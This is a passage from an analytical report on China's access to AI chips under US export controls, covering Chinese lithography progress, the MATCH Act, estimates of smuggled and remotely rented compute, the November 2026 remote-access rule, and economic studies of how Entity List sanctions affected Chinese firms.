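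The news suggests that the forecast dates were slightly too late. AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng's 2027 machine to resemble an ASML model from 2009. If Aishengna's machine is that good in 2026, projecting forward at ASML's later pace moves the forecast range from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

Five machines is very few compared with the 130 a year that ASML makes, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). But even a few machines could make many advanced chips. If a 7-nanometer wafer needs 35 immersion exposures and a good machine can do 100,000 a month, one machine could handle almost 3,000 wafers a month, about as many as Huawei needs for all of this year's Ascend 950 chips. Twenty could handle 57,000 a month, which is more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025.

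Much therefore depends on how good the Chinese machines are. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that volume manufacturing requires "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how accurately one exposure lines up with the last. Multipatterning needs far more accurate overlay, so a machine that makes good 28-nanometer chips may still be useless for 7-nanometer ones.

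Volume production of 7-nanometer chips on Chinese lithography machines before about 2030 would refute the forecast. The July report does not refute it, and a few deliveries by the end of the year would not either. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* raises the possibility that posturing and misperception distort how people understand Chinese lithography announcements, and SMEE's history gives good reason for caution. In December 2023, one of its shareholders announced online that SMEE had achieved a 28-nanometer machine, then quickly deleted the post.

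### The EUV prototype

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret government project had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Huawei is heavily involved. The builders used parts salvaged from older ASML machines or bought secondhand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them.

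People involved said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. One recruited engineer received an identification card under a false name, according to the copy of the Reuters report on SemiWiki. Reuters' sources also said export restrictions had for years slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency in chips. The sources were anonymous, but they knew the obstacles well because they took part in the work.

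The prototype had produced no chips by August 2026, according to James. AI Futures Project compares it to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV for commercial 5-nanometer production. Salvaged parts are enough for research but not for equipping a series of fabs. ASML bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, and Zeiss makes the optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML.

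Researchers linked to Tsinghua University are trying to avoid some of these difficulties by generating EUV light with a particle accelerator. If they succeed, China might not need to copy ASML's light source, but it would still need the optics and the rest of the machine.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese toolmakers have done much better with the machines that deposit and etch thin films, and already supply about 40 percent of the Chinese market for them. James reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but KLA is a weak comparison because its main business is inspection. Companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead those markets.

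AI Futures Project attributes some of the growth in Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools to chipmakers' response to export controls. Chinese fabs had little reason to switch to Chinese lithography machines because they could still buy ASML's older DUV machines, which give higher yields and process more wafers per hour. A complete ban on DUV sales would give them a reason to switch.

Better deposition and etching tools also help China do more with its DUV machines, because multipatterning relies on deposition and etching. But a fab needs every kind of machine, and a shortage of one can hold up the whole line. Inspection tools are among the harder ones for China to supply itself. Extra processing steps create more opportunities for defects and misalignment, and a fab that can't find them will struggle to raise its yield.

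An article by prominent Chinese academics and chip executives proposed three targets for the national plan that runs to 2030: securing the full supply chain for 28-nanometer chips, reaching stable production at 14 nanometers, and starting trial operation of an entirely Chinese 7-nanometer line. If that line moves from trials to large-scale production a few years later, it would fit the AI Futures range.

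### Machines already in China

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. Some are advanced models that the United States and the Netherlands have since restricted. Chinese customers provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about 16 percent in the first half of 2026. The decline may mean Chinese fabs have finished stockpiling, but The Straits Times reports that they are still buying many less advanced DUV machines.

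SMIC has enough imported machines for its present production of AI chips, and Huawei's main bottleneck this year is memory. Banning new machine sales in January would therefore have done little to reduce China's AI chip output in 2026. The effect would come later, when SMIC and CXMT tried to expand.

With Dutch permission, Chinese fabs can still buy ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine that can make 7-nanometer chips with multipatterning. As long as those sales continue, it matters much less that China may need until the mid-2030s to make an equivalent.

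Restricting servicing is the only way to affect the machines that China already has. They need maintenance and replacement parts, so a ban would gradually reduce how many wafers they can process. Chinese fabs could delay this by using some machines for spare parts, buying others secondhand and training their own technicians.

### The MATCH Act and the allies

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) to stop both the sale and the servicing of advanced chipmaking machines in China. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their companies' machines. Washington can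 claim jurisdiction because the machines contain American technology, such as light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013.

Supporters have spent months trying to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected in July that the move threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott endorsed the plan on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

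The text of the defense bill, released on December 8, includes a softened version. McGuire said it would still block exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027.

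The Netherlands has usually given in to American pressure on these controls. It blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, restricted some DUV machines in 2023 and has tightened its rules several times since. This time its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). The government's first aim was to get the act removed from the defense bill, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua and People's Daily Online belong to the Chinese state, which benefits from publicizing quarrels among American allies, but Western reports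 describe the Dutch position similarly.

The Dutch company ASML has up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that losing those sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster.

The act is less likely than the satellite controls to shift sales to a third country. Besides ASML, the only established maker of immersion DUV machines is Nikon, which had 1.3 percent of the market in 2024 and is based in Japan, another ally that the act targets. If both companies stop selling to China, it has to make the machines itself. Japan's cooperation would still be valuable then, because Chinese lithography machines may still depend on Japanese photoresist.

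If Washington forces the allies to comply, it could lose help that American law can't easily compel. Former ASML engineers were essential to the Chinese EUV prototype, and the Dutch government is developing rules that would make research institutions screen people before giving them access to sensitive technology. The Netherlands also has to investigate thefts from ASML and stop Dutch suppliers from selling parts to Chinese intermediaries. These measures would probably slow China's expansion less than a ban on selling and servicing DUV machines, but they could do more to delay China's ability to make its own machines.

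## Trade data and court records: how much computing power gets past the controls

While China works on its own chipmaking machines, its companies have kept getting access to American chips by smuggling them in or renting them remotely from cloud companies. Smuggling is hidden and cloud companies rarely disclose their customers, so outsiders have to estimate the volumes from criminal cases, interviews with sellers and mismatches in customs statistics. If smuggled and rented chips provide most of China's compute, then smuggling and remote access, rather than Chinese factories, have weakened the controls so far.

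### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips (H100e) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, or roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. Epoch separately estimated how much compute was diverted from the lawful supply chain and how much was resold to buyers in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

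The diversion route starts with cases from indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and just two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89 percent of that compute. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks authorities and journalists have detected:

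smuggled compute = detected compute that reached China ÷ detection rate

With a median detection rate of 25 percent, this route gives 530,000 H100e. Working backward, Epoch's model treats only about 130,000 H100e as detected compute that reached China. The detection rate then has an enormous effect on the answer:

| Detection rate | Smuggled compute by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
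| 25% | 520,000 H100e |
| 50% | 260,000 H100e |
| 80% | 160,000 H100e |

In the first row, China smuggled in more compute than it bought lawfully and made at home combined. In the last row, it smuggled in about an eighth as much.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch's estimate of 25 percent draws on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). The upper end of its range is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note. Epoch reasonably assumes a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling, because catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments too.

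The resale-based estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters investigating the market in 2024 found 70 to 100 sellers. For that year, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. The full model adds a larger estimate for 2025 and produces a two-year total of 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

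The agreement between the two routes offers only limited reassurance, because some of the same chips probably appear in both, and both could miss a company that quietly arranged its own imports. Epoch's model averages the two routes, which makes its combined range narrower than either route's own. That is justified only if their errors are mostly independent, and the true uncertainty is probably wider.

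Other estimates are similar, but they share much of the same evidence. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, while Epoch adapted CNAS's method for its resale route. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, and another indictment of that size could change all these estimates again.

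### Customs records

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers priced like those in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch's central estimate, through Malaysia alone. But customs agencies often record different figures for the same trade, so the gap supports little more than the conclusion that the data are consistent with smuggling.

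Malaysia's imports are weaker evidence of chips getting past the controls. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that the country imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Malaysia was building large data centers, and buyers had good reason to stock up because the Diffusion Rule's limits were due to start in May, though Washington dropped the rule that month and never enforced it. The import figures don't show whether the chips later left Malaysia.

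The largest and most recent estimate comes from *No Red Flags*, a December 4 SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), which reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. A data center needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, and a stock made up mostly of B200s would equal almost 2 million H100e. The upper end of Epoch's range is 1.6 million H100e, but that range only runs through the end of 2025.

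The gigawatt figure relies on SemiAnalysis's private data, so outsiders cannot check it. The public evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. This ratio is weaker evidence of evasion than its size suggests. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so every Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country widens the gap, even when the sale is lawful. The ratio will also be very large if Taiwan ships very little to China directly. In addition, the customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely.

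Nanos and colleagues used prices to separate out the AI servers. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, which is typical of a machine full of advanced AI chips and far more than an ordinary server costs. This is the most persuasive evidence, although an average price isn't enough to identify the chips inside. They estimate the value visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch estimated for the previous two years combined.

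Border seizures are tiny by comparison. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that customs officers seized 72 servers in June worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars (about US$13 million). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another interception in October. The two shipments together are worth about 0.2 percent of $11 billion. This is consistent with Epoch's 25 percent detection rate, because investigators may learn about a shipment long after it arrives.

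### Allegations and proof

American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to China. They allege that an intermediary company bought $2.5 billion of servers, could not have used most of them, and sent the bulk to China. They specifically allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Based on the allegation that the bulk went to China, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers arrived.

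Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. They may be in China, but they could also be in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't catalog. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

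On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A listing is an administrative decision and does not require a conviction. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed the listing for months.

By contrast, a plea deal supports the count of 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case. Those chips account for less than 1 percent of the compute in Epoch's list of cases. Leaving out Megaspeed and counting only the $510 million from the Supermicro case would cut the list's total from 282,000 H100e to about 60,000. Most of the estimated smuggling is therefore inferred from allegations, though the customs data make it hard to believe that the true total is as low as 60,000.

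In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He had resigned in November after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive and returned less than two weeks later. He testified that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Huang's testimony doesn't help much in estimating how much is smuggled, but it is some evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing it down.

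One of the largest known breaches involved Huawei's chips rather than Nvidia's. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, even though American rules had barred it from supplying Huawei since 2020. The orders came through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied having any business with Huawei. If a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, 2 million dies would still provide as much computing power as roughly 600,000 Nvidia H100s. That is close to Epoch's central estimate for all smuggled chips, and analysts usually count the Huawei chips as Chinese production.

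### China's total compute

ChinaTalk has the most complete public count. It covers the same four channels as the earlier equation for new compute, but totals the compute that Chinese companies have built up over several years.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
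| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the article, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, reasonably close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China.

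Rented compute is the largest and least certain entry. The four major American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity served Chinese firms. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the same data center, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

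Chinese companies' chips also rely partly on foreign-made dies. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one processor die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which use two. Together they contain 1.9 million dies. TSMC made enough dies to supply all of these chips, though it probably didn't supply them all, since SMIC also made Ascend dies. Even so, Chinese fabs had produced less than a third of the country's computing power by the end of 2025, and perhaps much less.

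Most of the compute Chinese companies use came from abroad, much of it through channels that Washington either failed to police or had left open. This seriously weakens the claim that China's industrial base has already defeated the controls. But the balance is changing. Epoch expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, almost as much as ChinaTalk's figure for all previous supply from Chinese chip companies.

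The same uncertainty explains why published figures for the compute gap differ so much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70 percent. Those figures leave out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. The next table includes both, assuming a world stock of 20 million H100e and an American share of 75 percent.

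| What counts as Chinese compute | H100e | Gap in installed stock |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in Epoch's ownership data | 1.0 million | 15:1 |
| Plus smuggled chips (Epoch's median) | 1.7 million | 9:1 |
| Plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk's median) | 2.7 million | 6:1 |

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, while the shares given by the Foundation for American Innovation imply five to one. Both figures could be right if they count different things. Some chips also belong in both countries' totals, such as those that the Chinese company ByteDance rents in Malaysia from their American owner, Oracle.

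### The November 2026 rule

Until last month, it was mostly lawful for a Chinese firm to rent advanced chips from a foreign company that owned them, even though exporters needed a license to send the firm the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that this license requirement has applied since November 2023 to exports to Chinese-owned companies, even those outside China.

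The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it will provide "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data center starts serving such customers after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a license too.

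The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Huawei's Eric Xu says leading Chinese laboratories now need clusters of 200,000 chips, and 760 is less than half a percent of that. A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centers, but the rule adds together sites that are networked to work as one. Training a leading model while staying under the threshold would be extremely difficult.

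The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17 to get a license. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could still allow a lot of renting. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see. That exemption may be hard to police, because an operator can't always tell what a customer is running.

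Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the countries where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Washington threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia may find it hard to comply. Its trade minister said the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying the chips and asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

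Banks and suppliers had begun to react before BIS released the rule. Teoh (2026) reported on November 13, in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that banking executives said lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers. Nanos and colleagues cite a press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Such caution can work faster than prosecutions, but it also hurts customers with no connection to China. Chinese laboratories are also under pressure. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that their models may fall as much as nine months behind.

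The foundry provisions address the weakness that the TSMC case exposed. Foundries and packaging companies already have to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip if the designer ordering it lacks American approval. They can overcome that presumption with certain kinds of evidence, but the new rule removes some of those options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to use a foreign fab, which matters more while China's own fabs have trouble making large dies.

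Enforcement will be the hard part. BIS has to enforce the rule, but its own press release says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule before.

Data centers inside the United States remain a large gap in the controls. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent American ones. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control both. Until Congress passes something like it, Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. American authorities can at least inspect those sites or shut them down, which they can't do with smuggled chips in China.

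The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also allows some chips to be exported to China lawfully, with case-by-case approval. A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may be no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States. Because this cap rises with American sales, it sets no fixed limit on how much computing power China receives.

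### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of how much all these channels matter. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute. In one scenario, a transactional policy directs Chinese renting through large American cloud companies. In another, strict enforcement curbs smuggling and renting and ends H200 sales.

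| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese production | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7:1 | 5:1 | 3:1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12:1 | 17:1 | 5:1 |

The rise from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027 is plausible but would be hard to achieve. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips make up 52 percent of Chinese compute, so removing both would double the gap. But enforcement can't retrieve chips already smuggled in, and ending the rentals alone would raise a gap of 6:1 to about 9:1. The rest of the rise would have to come from keeping new chips out during 2027 while the American stock kept growing. That leaves little time, so enforcement would have to be strong and court cases fast.

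Rhodium's 2030 figures also seem to be based on the assumption that Chinese factories will make the same amount whichever policy Washington chooses, with imports and rentals added on top. With slow Chinese production, Chinese firms would have 6 percent as much compute as the United States under strict enforcement and 20 percent under the transactional policy. With fast production, they would have 20 and 33 percent. The difference between the two policies is about 14 percentage points in either case. Huang, by contrast, argues that strict enforcement would itself turn slow production into fast production.

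The fast case also looks very optimistic about China's factories. If Nvidia's output grew as Epoch expects until 2028 and then stayed level, Nvidia would make about 370 million H100e from 2026 through 2030. A three-quarters US share would be about 280 million. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make at most about 35 million over the same years. The gap would be 8 to 1, without counting Google's chips or those of smaller Chinese designers. A gap of 5 to 1 would require even faster Chinese growth or slower American construction, perhaps because of an electricity shortage.

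Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Chinese companies would then keep getting some American chips, but too unreliably for Beijing to give up on making its own.

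## Studies of firms: whether export controls slow or speed a rival's industry

Economists have tested a narrower version of Huang's backfire argument by following companies after Washington restricted sales to them. Most of their studies use the Entity List. By default, BIS refuses exporters a license to supply most Chinese firms on the list.

### How the comparison works

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a Chinese company's revenue grows from 100 to 110 after the United States puts it on an export control list, while revenue at similar unlisted companies grows from 100 to 130. The estimated effect of the listing is a loss of 20, even though the company's revenue rose, because the company would presumably have grown like the others without the listing.

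The estimate depends on finding companies similar to the listed ones, but Washington doesn't choose its targets at random. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that productive firms with large government subsidies were more likely to be listed. Such firms might have grown unusually fast even without being listed. Researchers therefore match each listed firm with unlisted ones of similar size, industry and history, and check that both groups followed the same trend before the listing. They can't match on factors missing from the data, such as secret military contracts.

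Listing a firm may also affect unlisted firms. If customers leave a listed firm for an unlisted competitor, the competitor's growth makes the comparison overstate the listed firm's loss. If unlisted firms do more research because they fear being listed next, the comparison misses part of the response.

Comparing listed with unlisted firms also cancels out anything that affects both groups equally. If the controls prompted Beijing to subsidize the whole chip industry, both groups would benefit and the comparison would show no effect. This limitation is especially important for Huang's argument, because the studies can measure what a listing did to a firm but could completely miss the controls backfiring at the national level.

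### American suppliers and their Chinese customers

The best-known study, *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and first circulated as "Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling". It matches three American restriction lists to a database of business relationships. Its stock market sample covers 250 events and 156 American suppliers from 2010 to 2022.

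In the 20 days after Washington restricted a Chinese customer, the American supplier's shares fell 2.5 percent more than the wider market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. These sums reflect what investors expected the companies to lose over many years, not lost annual sales. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to similar exporters, though their capital spending held up. They also dropped many Chinese customers that Washington had not restricted, and over the next three years they did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries.

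The Chinese customers adjusted faster. They took on enough new Chinese suppliers that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries.

Stock prices suggest that investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster, reports an abnormal return of 3.48 percent for the Chinese suppliers of listed firms and a loss of 2.93 percent for their American suppliers.

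But in a count of suppliers, a new Chinese supplier counts as much as the American one it replaced, even if its chips are slower or fail more often. A survey by the US-China Business Council has the same weakness. According to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), 82 percent of the member firms waiting for export licenses said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council's members also had a reason to say this, because they want faster licenses. Most of the delayed products were already on sale in China, unlike advanced AI chips on Nvidia's level.

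Allied companies may gain more than Chinese ones when America restricts chip sales alone. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) modeled a complete end to American chip sales to China. American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese firms would pick up only $9 billion of that, while South Korean firms would gain $21 billion and European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms a combined $41 billion. Long's institute, ITIF, favors as few chip controls as possible, and a one-year estimate leaves out what firms learn over time. The estimate still suggests a trade-off for Washington. If the allies join the ban, China loses far more chips at once, but its own producers no longer have to compete with Korean or Taiwanese ones.

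### What happened to the Chinese firms

The largest estimate of harm comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the American government. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) followed 149 listed firms using data up to 2024. They estimate that a listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent over five years. The firms' solvency did not change significantly, so they seem to have shrunk without going bankrupt. But the sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, so it leaves out any that collapsed quickly.

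Some of the lost revenue may also have moved to other companies. A listed company can shift business to a related company with a different name, and Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this in their data. Customers may have switched to unlisted Chinese competitors too. In either case, the listed firm would shrink much more than the industry.

Hayakawa and Yang found much less damage. They studied companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022 and treated every traded company in a sanctioned group as sanctioned. This reduces the distortion from groups shifting business between their companies, but it also counts companies that Washington had not restricted. In the first year, assets fell by about 6 percent and total income did not change significantly. Government subsidies rose by about 23 percent, so Beijing seems to have offset part of the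 damage. The fall in assets was not significant when they used a second method.

The studies disagree most about innovation. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending. They suspect that some earlier studies found an increase because those studies divided research spending by assets. If a firm spends 10 on research and its assets fall from 100 to 94, the ratio rises from 10 percent to 10.6 percent even though spending hasn't changed. But Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, used companies from the same exchanges over nearly the same years and found that being put on the Entity List significantly raised both research and patent applications. Because the data are so similar, the results probably depend a lot on how researchers build the comparison.

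In *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank study, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) estimated that listed firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Firms without American partners filed more patents after being listed. Listed firms that already had many patents lost less than others. This suggests that much of the damage came from losing contact with American researchers, and that the strongest Chinese firms were the hardest to slow.

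Liu and colleagues found that export controls encourage innovation, although their study appeared earlier as evidence that controls deter it. They examined a 2007 rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported only products in the removed ones. This comparison is probably fairer than one based on the Entity List, because BIS chose products rather than individual Chinese companies.

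Firms that had imported the restricted goods bought 89.5 percent less of them from the United States and 55.4 percent less overall, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost American imports. The firms then raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. When Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely, the rise in patent applications remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer significant.

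The study found a 361 percent rise in patents on the restricted technologies among Chinese suppliers of those goods. That rise was from a low base, going from about 2 patents per 100 suppliers each year to about 9.

| Study | Control | Estimated effect on Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Assets −6%, subsidies +23%, no clear change in research spending |
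| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | Research and patents up |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Patents −9.9%, or −14% adjusted for quality |
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on dual-use goods | Research spending +49%, patents +41% |

Some of these results are compatible, since a firm can lose sales and still do more research, and the 2007 rule restricted goods without directly cutting firms off from American colleagues. Together, the studies strongly suggest that controls sometimes stimulate research in the country they target. None of them isolates the effect of the countrywide chip controls that began in October 2022, and advanced AI chips are much harder to copy than most of the goods on the 2007 list.

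### Why more patents need not mean more chips

A patent shows that an idea was new enough to protect, but a chip factory has to carry out hundreds of steps, nearly all of them without error, and companies often keep the details secret instead of patenting them. Better etching patents also don't raise Huawei's output while it is short of high-bandwidth memory.

Research spending is an even less direct measure, because it shows only effort. Suppose a Chinese company spends a billion yuan copying a machine it used to import. Its research budget has grown, but even if the copy works, the company has only regained what it had before, using money that might otherwise have gone into something new.

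The 2007 study gives some sign of this gap between research and output. The affected firms patented more, but their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research ever made firms substantially more productive. Such gains could have come after their data end in 2013, since research often takes many years to pay off.

A better test of whether export controls on AI chips have backfired would be to compare China's monthly output of working chips, its yields and its chips' performance with what it would have achieved without the controls.

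### What China would have done anyway

China's self-sufficiency program began before the export controls, so the controls can't explain all of the industry's growth since 2022. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public funding since the program's launch in 2014 and 2015 at about $150 billion.

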